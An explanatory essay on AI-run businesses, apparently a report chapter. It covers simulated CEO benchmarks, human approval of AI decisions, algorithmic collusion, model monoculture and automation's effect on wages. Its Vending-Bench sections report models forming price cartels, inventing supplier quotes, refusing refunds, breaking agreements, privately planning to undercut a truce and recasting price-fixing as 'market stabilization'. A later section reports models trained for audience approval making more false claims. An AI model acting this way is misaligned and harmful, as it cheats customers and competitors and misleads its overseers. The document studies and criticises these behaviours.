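*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models as chief executive of a simulated software company. The simulation mostly follows fixed rules, because suppliers played by AI can reward promises that no real supplier would accept. Each model started with $1 million and no customers and ran the company for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying advertising, paying for research and negotiating with large clients. Customers' tastes, the economy and competitors' products kept changing, and the model had to work out from cancellations and complaints what customers wanted.

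Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any attempt with more money than they started with. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two attempts.

A simple program that used no AI model made $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program and reported the best one, so the comparison with the models favors the program. The program ran the company without asking anyone for approval, so its success is a reason to doubt the models' judgement but little evidence about whether a human manager would have improved their results.

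Short trials of the simulation can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues told models to earn as much as possible in 50 days, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with. Yet in 500 days, Claude Fable 5 made more than twelve times its starting money.

A large final balance can be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left after about day 420. Both had money in the bank on day 501 but no business to continue. Only Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week.

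Newer models did far better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 finished its best attempt with about $71,000, while its successor Opus 4.8 finished with $2.4 million. GPT-5.5 finished with about $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. The models in MMM-Bench are even newer, but they lost money with real customers, so success in a simulation has not yet carried over to an open market.

### Approving only the larger decisions

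The best commercial result so far comes from a company that kept a person in charge. The startup Skyfall AI buys small online businesses and runs them with a network of AI agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7% by November 2026. A second was 3% below its level at purchase, though Skyfall AI says it had been shrinking for five years before its revenue stabilized. The third was too new to judge.

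A human owner sets the goals and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software compares the proposed action with the owner's rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to see anything larger. The bakery chain uses the same approach when it checks only the ten largest orders. By the definition used here, all three businesses are human-directed, although AI does most of the work.

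The evidence is thin. Skyfall supplied the figures itself, they cover revenue, not profit, and Steve had run the first two businesses for little more than two months. A new owner's money and attention can raise a small company's revenue under any management. Nobody ran a similar business without the approvals, so it is impossible to tell whether the approvals helped.

When Skyfall announced its plans in July, it expected to reduce human involvement gradually, according to Gil (2026) in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. It has since set aside $2 million to buy five more startups and run them completely autonomously. An owner could reach full autonomy by raising the refund limit from $30 to $300 and then to $3,000, as long as nothing went wrong, much like the companies in Hendrycks's account that gradually drop their checks.

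### When a person makes the result worse

Human approval helps only if the person's corrections are right more often than wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

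Whether combining people with an AI system helped depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognizing birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69% because people sometimes overruled the system when it was right. Combinations did worse mainly on tasks that involved decisions, and better on tasks that involved creating something.

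Those experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used much weaker systems than today's, but the pattern is still bad news for human managers. If AI systems become better than people at business decisions, a manager who overrules them by instinct would be like the people who judged the hotel reviews. A manager could avoid this by intervening only where people still know more, for instance about a legal dispute or a quarrel with the landlord, but the experiments suggest that people often can't recognize those cases.

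A newer experiment shows AI replacing colleagues more than it replaces the person in charge. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. A company could therefore employ fewer people and still have a person choose the product. The experiment did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining person was needed.

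Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Steering a code change may take only a short instruction, and it is a much smaller decision than what to build or whether to close a department. Still, if a leading AI developer with strong reasons to automate needs people for most changes to its software, few ordinary companies are likely to manage without them in their main decisions.

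### How to tell when approval stops paying

No fully autonomous business in these trials drove a human-directed competitor out of an open market. Most lost money, and the more successful ones relied on people for approvals, legal standing or rescue. For now, a company that removes its last human manager probably gives up more than it saves, except perhaps in very simple businesses such as vending machines. Models have improved so quickly from one generation to the next that this could change within a few years.

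The trials provide much less evidence about survival, which the argument about selection depends on. A company with a 10% chance of failing in a year has only about a 0.1% chance of failing in 77 hours. Fifteen such companies would almost certainly all survive a trial as short as MMM-Bench, and so would fifteen companies twice as likely to fail.

A proper test would be a longer version of the experiment with a hundred identical AI-run shops, half of which need human approval. Researchers would have to choose that half at random, because owners who trust AI completely may also differ in other ways, such as the industry they prefer or the risks they take. After several years, they would compare how many businesses in each half had survived and how much profit those businesses had made after subtracting the cost of running the models, the approvers' pay, and any fines or damages.

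Such a test would be expensive. The researchers would need to follow roughly 260 businesses in each half for three years to have a four in five chance of distinguishing a yearly failure rate of 10% from one of 15%. If the businesses without human approval survived more often and earned more after all these costs, human direction would have become a handicap in that industry.

A company could get an earlier and cheaper warning from its own records. Steve attaches a forecast to some of its proposals and later compares it with the result. An owner could also record every proposal that people wanted to overrule, carry out a random half of the low-risk ones anyway, and compare the results with those of the overruled half. As long as the overruled half does better by more than the approvals cost, human approval is worth keeping. Once it does worse, overruling proposals loses the company money on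 top of whatever the approvals cost.

Human direction would probably become a handicap in small decisions first. A company that orders flour thousands of times a year can soon tell whether having people check the orders is worth the money. The same company may decide whether to enter a new country only once in ten years, and a mistake could ruin it. Its owners would have little evidence about whether AI makes such decisions better than they do, and continuing to make such rare decisions themselves would cost very little.

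## Whether AI-run organizations would stay rivals and stay different

Customers of an AI-run company can still get a good deal if the company has to compete for them. But rivals may stop competing, by keeping prices high together or by merging. Or they may keep competing but rely on so few AI models that they all make the same decisions.

### High prices without an agreement

In the price war between the two spectacles companies, each cut its price because the cut won it every customer. That reasoning leaves out later weeks. If the companies expect to compete again next week, each also has to consider how the other will respond to a cut.

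Suppose each company charges $100 as long as the other does, but drops to $41 for good once the other undercuts it. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. A company that stays at $100 earns $30,000 every week. If it cuts its price to $99, it earns $59,000 in the first week and $500 in every later week. Compared with staying at $100, it earns $29,000 more in the first week and $29,500 less in every week after that.

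Let δ be what a dollar earned next week is worth to the company today. Staying at $100 pays if

30,000 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 59,000 + 500 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

A company would keep its price up if it valued next week's dollar at about 50 cents or more today (δ ≥ 0.50), and most companies value it at nearly a full dollar. This is called tacit collusion because neither company has to contact the other.

More competitors make undercutting more tempting. With ten companies, each earns $6,000 a week at $100, while one that undercuts the rest still earns $59,000 in the first week. The threshold for δ rises to 0.90, and to 0.98 with fifty companies. But at an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.999 from one week to the next, so in theory even fifty companies could keep the price at $100. In practice, they would have trouble agreeing on a price without discussing it and would struggle to notice when one of them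 cut it.

AI could make both tasks easier. A company that cuts its price gains about $3 if its rival's software matches the cut within a minute. If the rival is a shopkeeper who checks competitors' prices once a month, the company gets a month of extra sales.

### From simple programs to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether software would find such strategies by itself. Its programs used Q-learning, which means they tried different prices and kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each. Two such programs, competing in a simulated market, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price. Some economists doubt that this was real coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites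 studies in which programs ended up with high prices because they had not experimented enough.

Q-learning programs also often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first circulated in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents running on GPT-4 to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning coordination. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and their written plans showed that they were trying to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

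Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee recounts that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Most of these experiments pitted a program against a copy of itself, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences matter. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Some were told to be patient, meaning to care about long-term profit, and others to care only about the short term.

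| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| One with full data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

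The short-term agent had little reason to protect next month's profit, so the patient agent could not rely on it. An agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices could not reliably detect or punish a price cut. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

The last three results suggest that buyers are fairly safe once five companies compete. Lee's experiment casts doubt on this, because four sellers could collude very successfully, depending on the model they ran on. The experiment used cheap models from four developers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Four firms sold similar products in a simulated market for 200 rounds. They saw one another's past prices but could not communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times.

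Each product cost $1 to make, taking the simulation's units as dollars. The competitive price was $1.33, and a monopolist owning all four firms would have charged $2.05. Lee measured collusion as the share of the extra monopoly profit that the firms captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit per firm was about 0.08 and the monopoly profit about 0.20, so an average profit of 0.14 would give a Δ of roughly one half.

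When all four firms used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using OpenAI's GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and they lost sales.

Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Collusion was higher in markets that included Gemini than its partners' behaviour would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Collusion was lower in markets that included Claude, because Claude opened with a lower price and cut it when its rivals cut theirs. Only the market with one firm running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

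When Gemini led prices up, the other models priced a few cents below it and took many of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator who looked for the company that raised the price would therefore often miss the companies that profited most from the increase.

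### Vending machines on the same street

In these experiments the agents could choose only a price. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, several AI models run machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can also email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored only on its own final balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

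Collusion was not necessary to win. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who complained of a faulty item. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refunded nobody. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a cartel that held, at buyers' expense. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with two competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against any competitor that went back to lower prices, much like the punishment in the spectacles example.

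In June, Claude Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and finished last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs also ran 24 games of a separate, internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 games, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone. In one Arena game, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered passing it off as "market stabilization".

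*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the July round, in which Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems but saw only human names. They could complain to a management address, which always replied that it might or might not act but never acted.

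All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched its price. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Opus 5 next suggested that each machine sell different products, so that nobody would have to trust anyone else on price. Sol wanted price floors instead. Opus 5 refused because these would break American antitrust law, but it later changed its mind and offered a truce in the "penny war" by email, which Sol turned down. In its private reasoning, Opus 5 planned to keep undercutting Sol on the most profitable items despite the truce.

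The three models made several more deals and broke them. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 took a week to disclose that it had broken one of its agreements with Kimi.

Opus 5 came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400 and ahead of Kimi's $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives its average balance in this competition as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure on the leaderboard for the single-player test. The mistake makes deception look more profitable than it was.

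By September, Andon Labs had run four games between the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and found no cartels. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. The three newer models finished with about $26,600 between them, about 50% more than the three in July. This does not show that collusion loses money, because the newer models may have been better at business.

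The Arena may exaggerate how readily AI systems collude. The models often knew that no real customers would suffer, and their instructions were to care only about their final balance. In tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*. But a real owner might also tell a system to maximize profit and threaten to replace it. Four games are also too few to show that the newest models would never collude, especially with different partners.

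### What customers gain when a cartel breaks

Sol's first breach of the price agreement saved customers one cent a bottle. At $2.14, Sol still made 64 cents on a drink that cost it $1.50. Customers gain a lot only if the breach starts a price war that brings the price close to cost.

Buyers also gain more if cartels break quickly. Suppose the spectacles companies charge $100 for nine weeks, fight a price war at $41 for one week, and then make another deal. The average price is $94.10, so buyers are not much better off than under a cartel that never breaks. If the companies colluded for only one week in ten, the average would be $46.90. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to what customers pay. Opus 5's 11 breaches also mean that it had made at least 11 agreements.

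Rivals who cheat one another may also treat customers badly. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 kept ignoring complaints because it saw no clear penalty. A real shop that never refunded anyone might lose its customers, or its right to take card payments.

Instructions might prevent some collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid it affected their behaviour. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Lee summarizes, found that a written prohibition alone did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Brin's idea of paying AI systems to expose one another could be a form of enforcement, though Sol's complaints to management show that such reports don't help if nobody acts on them.

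### Mergers and dependence on a rival

Companies in a cartel remain separate, so any of them can leave, but a merger removes that possibility. After a price war, each of the two spectacles companies earns $500 a week, but a single owner of both could charge $100 and earn $60,000 a week. One company could offer the other's owner $25,000 a week, fifty times the current profit, and keep $35,000 for itself. Companies would gain more from a merger when competition between them is fiercer, which is one reason antitrust law restricts mergers.

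Mergers between human firms often disappoint because the firms' staff and habits do not fit together. AI-run companies built from the same template might merge within hours, since they would already keep accounts and place orders in the same way. Competition between them could then end much sooner after their owners agreed to merge than it would between human firms.

A company can also gain control over a rival without buying it. In the July round, Opus 5 started selling goods wholesale to the other machines, though nobody had asked for this. It offered large discounts, but only to buyers who set the retail prices it wanted. Fable 5 had earlier planned something similar, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

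Under this scheme, one of two spectacle companies might supply the other's lenses and charge so much for them that the other cannot sell a pair for less than $95. Shoppers would still see two brands, but the supplier would decide the price of both.

Opus 5's scheme failed because Sol refused the terms and reported the scheme to management. Sol could also buy drinks from other wholesalers. An AI-run company that rented its model and computers from a competitor might have fewer alternatives. If only three suppliers offered a good enough model, and one of them also sold spectacles, refusing that supplier's terms could put the company out of business.

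### Whether many powers would end as one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how a singleton, or single world power, might arise from a world with many powers. One organization could make a technological breakthrough that left the others far behind. AI could also remove some of the limits on an organization's size. Large human organizations waste much effort because their members have their own aims, but thousands of copies of one AI system might all work for the same goal.

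Organizations could also unite by treaty. Two powers that spend heavily on defending themselves against each other would both save money by uniting, but they usually don't because neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. Bostrom thought that advanced AI might make promises easier to check and enforce, for example by letting each side inspect the systems the other uses to make decisions.

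The argument for a trend towards a single power is stronger if mergers are permanent and no new organizations appear. Suppose there are 1,000 independent organizations, and each year 5% of them merge into others. With no entrants, only one would be left after about 135 years. If 20 new organizations appeared each year, the number would level off at 400. The trend therefore depends on whether new organizations can still get started, and a power that already controlled the supply of computers could stop them.

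The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a different reason to doubt that advanced AI systems would unite. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a large number of services, each with a limited task, such as designing a circuit, checking the design or estimating its cost. He argued that people could readily avoid collusion among such systems by giving them different knowledge, tasks and rewards. For example, a checker rewarded for finding faults in a circuit gains nothing by helping the designer hide them.

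A conspiracy is also harder to keep secret when it involves more systems that act independently. If ten systems must keep quiet and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the plan has about a 35% chance of staying secret. With fifty systems, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if all fifty were copies of one model, they might all keep quiet or all talk, and the chance would then be close to 90%.

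Lee's results partly support Drexler. Two GPT firms out of four were enough to stop any market from settling on a stable price, so including one particular model can prevent coordination. But in most markets that mixed two models, firms colluded about as much as in markets with only one. Lee's firms also all had the same task, maximizing profit from the same sort of product, so the experiments did not test the differences in tasks that Drexler's reply mainly relies on.

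His reply is also about systems that people have deliberately arranged to check one another. Competition between companies might not produce that arrangement, because a company that owned both the circuit designer and the checker could reward both for shipping the product on time.

### A thousand firms on three models

Legally independent companies can still behave alike if they use the same AI. This is called monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every plant is genetically the same. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the first formal analysis of monoculture in algorithms and showed that it can do harm even without such a disaster.

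In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each can use a shared algorithm to rank them or make its own, less accurate assessment. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it and it ranks a good applicant too low, both overlook her. If they assessed applicants separately, one firm might notice her even if the other didn't. The two firms can therefore hire worse people overall than if each had made its own assessment, even though the algorithm is more accurate.

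An applicant may lose more than the firms do. Suppose a woman who would repay a loan applies to ten banks, and each wrongly rejects 30% of people like her. If the banks decide independently, she has less than one chance in 100,000 of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, her chance is 30%. If they use three models that make independent mistakes, it is 2.7%. Applying to another bank helps her only if that bank uses a different model.

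Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if each had guessed randomly among three wrong answers. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes in total, but a customer harmed by one of the remaining mistakes may find that every competitor makes it too.

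The pricing experiments show that the latest models still differ in some ways. GPT and Claude behaved very differently under identical instructions in Lee's markets, and only one of three models proposed cartels in Andon Labs' June games. Models may therefore agree on the answers to test questions and still differ in how they deal with competitors.

Monoculture affects pluralism as well as customers. Suppose a city council asks 1,000 companies whether to allow driverless delivery vans in the centre at night. 600 of them use one AI model, 300 use a second and 100 use a third. Each company asks its model to study the proposal and write a reply. The first model judges the vans safe, the second judges them unsafe, and the third judges them safe below 20 kilometres an hour. The council receives 1,000 letters containing only three points of view.

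Even three may be too high a count, because most of the companies use the same model. Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. For the models, that gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Dividing 1 by 0.46 gives about 2.2, so the letters are about as diverse as if the companies were split evenly between two models. If the first model's developer released an update that judged the vans unsafe, 600 companies could reverse their positions overnight.

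But companies can give the same model different aims. A hotel might ask it to protect guests' sleep, while a grocer asks for the cheapest deliveries, so their letters would disagree even though the same model wrote both. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, agents running on the same model colluded less when their aims differed, which suggests that such instructions have a real effect.

Different aims would preserve some pluralism, but the organizations would still share the model's blind spots. If the model did not account for the vans' sensors working badly in snow, neither the hotel nor the grocer would warn the council. Someone who used another model or had driven a van in winter would be more likely to notice the problem.

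A company has little reason to use a different model from its rivals at its own expense. If the second-best model makes slightly more mistakes, a bank that uses it will lose a little money on bad loans. The bank gets some of the benefit of being different, because it can lend to good customers whom its rivals have wrongly rejected, but much of the benefit goes to those customers. Companies are therefore most likely to keep using different models where doing so is profitable, for example where different models are best at different jobs, or where a bank can earn enough from the people every other bank has turned away.

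## Whether people's choices would still decide which organizations survive

A choice of many AI-run companies helps people only if they have money to spend. A company survives as long as somebody pays it enough to cover its costs. Until now the payer has usually been a person, or another company whose customers were people. A spectacles company buys glass from a factory, which buys sand and electricity from others. None of these suppliers has to care about eyesight, but if people stop buying spectacles, they all get fewer orders.

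Some people buy from companies whose values they share, but Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary preferences, such as wanting coffee in the morning, do far more to steer the economy.

Companies respond to people's spending rather than their needs, so someone with $1,000 to spend has ten times the influence of someone with $100, and someone with nothing has none. Human demand can also keep terrible businesses going. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, human trafficking survives because people pay for it.

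People could lose their influence as buyers if their wages fell, if organizations became one another's main customers, or if AI systems made people's choices for them.

### Layoffs that cost other companies their customers

A company that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then have less to spend as customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a mathematical model to test whether companies that foresaw this problem would hold back. They concluded that competition would prevent them from doing so.

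This example converts the ratios from one of the paper's illustrations into dollars. Seven identical companies sell the same product. A task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does it, so automating it saves $70. A worker who loses her job recovers 30% of her pay through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. Workers spend half their income on the product, so the seven companies together lose $35 in sales for each task any of them automates.

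The seven companies share that loss equally, so the one that automated the task loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose the other $30. The automating company therefore weighs a saving of $70 against a loss of only $5.

Suppose handing the easiest task over to AI costs almost nothing, and the cost rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Each company keeps automating until handing over the next task would cost $65, at which point AI does 65% of the work. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

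In general, let s be the saving on each automated task, ℓ the sales that all the companies together lose, N the number of companies, and k the rate at which automation gets harder. Companies that decide separately each automate a share of their tasks equal to

(s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

Companies that decided together to maximize their total profit would automate only

(s − ℓ) ÷ k

The gap between the two is ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k, which grows with the number of companies. With the figures above, the model gives these results:

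| Companies | Tasks automated | Workers' income, compared with no automation | Owners' gain per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 75.5% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 63.3% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 54.5% | $1.63 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 51.2% | $0.12 |

In this model, more competition leaves both workers and owners with less money. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales when automation cuts workers' income, so it automates less. In an industry with a hundred companies, each one ignores almost all of that loss, and the owners gain hardly anything from automation. Competition between AI-run sellers can lower prices for buyers, but in the model it also reduces buyers' income.

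A company cannot avoid the loss by choosing not to automate. Suppose AI costs $80 a task and automation is equally easy everywhere. A company that automates alone saves $20 and loses $5 in sales, so it gains $15 a task. If all seven companies automate, each saves $20 and loses $35, which leaves it $15 worse off than if none had. But a company that held back while the other six automated would lose $30 and save nothing. Each company does better by automating whatever the others do, so it would gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

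In the model, better AI makes the problem worse. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each company automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but the gains cancel out once they all do it.

The model covers one sector and one period, and all its companies are identical. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the real problem is probably larger, because layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in others. It could also be smaller, because owners in the basic version spend none of their profits on the product, and that money counts as lost even if they spend it in another sector. With only one period, the model also leaves out retraining, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept would shrink the problem over time. If the displaced workers found better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little. Because the companies are identical, the model cannot show whether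 human-directed or AI-run ones would survive.

The loss in goods may also be smaller than the loss in dollars. In the basic model, companies make as much as before, and the price falls until everything sells. People who still have an income can then buy more with each dollar, but this does little to help those who have lost most of theirs.

### American pay and profits in 2026

If companies were caught in this trap, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would expect profits to fall while many workers lost their jobs. But American corporate profits grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the economy grew by 6% in dollar terms, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The trap is therefore not visible in the national figures. It could still exist in industries with many small companies, such as customer support, which is one of the places where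 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking first.

Pay has not kept up with profits. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the economy earns, in the third quarter. The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. People don't necessarily earn less than before, since pay can rise while profits rise faster.

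Another official measure of the labour share, which covers businesses outside farming, is also at a record low. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, down from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Neither figure is comparable with the labour share of roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which was calculated differently.

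AI cannot have caused most of the decline in labour's share of US national income. The decline began in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among its causes. AI may have contributed recently. An economist at the bank ING, cited by S&P Global (2026), thinks AI has let many firms delay or reduce hiring.

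When a dollar moves from wages to profits, it usually still belongs to a person, because people own most companies, directly or through pension funds. The move shifts influence from workers to owners, and many people own very little. But people as a group lose influence over what companies produce only if the money stops reaching them at all.

### Growing richer while steering less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer, perhaps from stock or government payments, while their share of total spending shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

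Suppose people spend $70 of every $100 and AI-run organizations spend the other $30. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and the organizations' by 10%, then after thirty years people spend $127 and the organizations $523. People can buy 81% more if prices stay the same, but their share of spending has dropped from 70% to under 20%. Businesses that serve people, such as bakeries and opticians, still operate. But most new factories and laboratories are built to serve AI-run organizations, and a company can do very well without selling anything to a person.

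For organizations to survive without serving people, they would have to buy things for their own ends. Today, a chipmaker's orders usually trace back to people who pay for the results. An AI-run organization with no human owner could instead spend all its earnings on growth, for example by buying chips to run models that design better chips, and never pay a dividend. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy eventually devoted almost entirely to AI operations, including vast computing centres whose calculations mean nothing to people. Critch's Production Web works in much the same way once its companies trade mainly with one another.

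Human owners of an AI-run organization will eventually want to take money out and spend it, so how far human demand could fade depends a good deal on who owns these organizations. But if an owner never withdraws any money, the organization can keep buying from other AI-run organizations.

Relative disempowerment could become absolute if people and AI-run organizations needed the same scarce resources, such as the land, energy and raw materials that Kulveit and colleagues name. Suppose that people in the example spent half of their original $70 on housing, food and heating. If AI-run organizations bid up these prices fivefold, the same necessities would cost $175, more than the $127 that people now have. People could not afford them even if films and medical advice were free.

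Prices need not rise like that, because the same organizations might produce much cheaper energy and food, and only land is hard to make more of. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry that suppliers could stop serving people because other customers pay better. A flour mill might close because its site and electricity connection were worth more to a data centre, even if people would still pay the old price for bread.

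Rising wages would not be a reliable sign that this danger was far off. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before AI can do everything.

### When an AI system does the shopping

People with plenty of money could also lose influence by letting AI systems decide how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues mention product recommendations as an early example. They argue that this would weaken human preferences, but they do not measure the effect.

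Someone buying glasses might ask an AI assistant to order a good pair for under $60. If buyers like her never look at the alternatives, the companies that survive will be those the assistants pick. She may be better off, because her assistant can read test reports on lens coatings that she would never open. But it might also favour sellers with long, tidy product descriptions, or sellers that pay its developer a commission.

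Human shoppers have odd preferences too, but those preferences vary from person to person. If a third of all households used the same assistant, one update to how it ranked sellers could put a company out of business even if no customer had ever complained about it. People would still provide the money, but the assistant's developer would have much of the influence that spending it once gave them.

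### Models trained to win customers and votes

If people keep both their money and their choices, companies will have to win their approval, and AI systems will learn to do that. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this learning affects a model's honesty.

El and Zou used two small, openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 8 billion adjustable numbers. The models wrote advertisements for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the versions on the one most of the audience preferred. In a variant of the method, they also trained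 it to predict the audience's comments.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases for each task, against the same models before training. Another AI system checked the messages for false or misleading claims. With the variant that used comments, the results were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
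|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one example, the original advertisement for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product information. In another, a trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news article gave it as at least 78. Both models' campaign statements also became more populist, for example by attacking the "radical progressive left". The models did all this although they were instructed to stay truthful.

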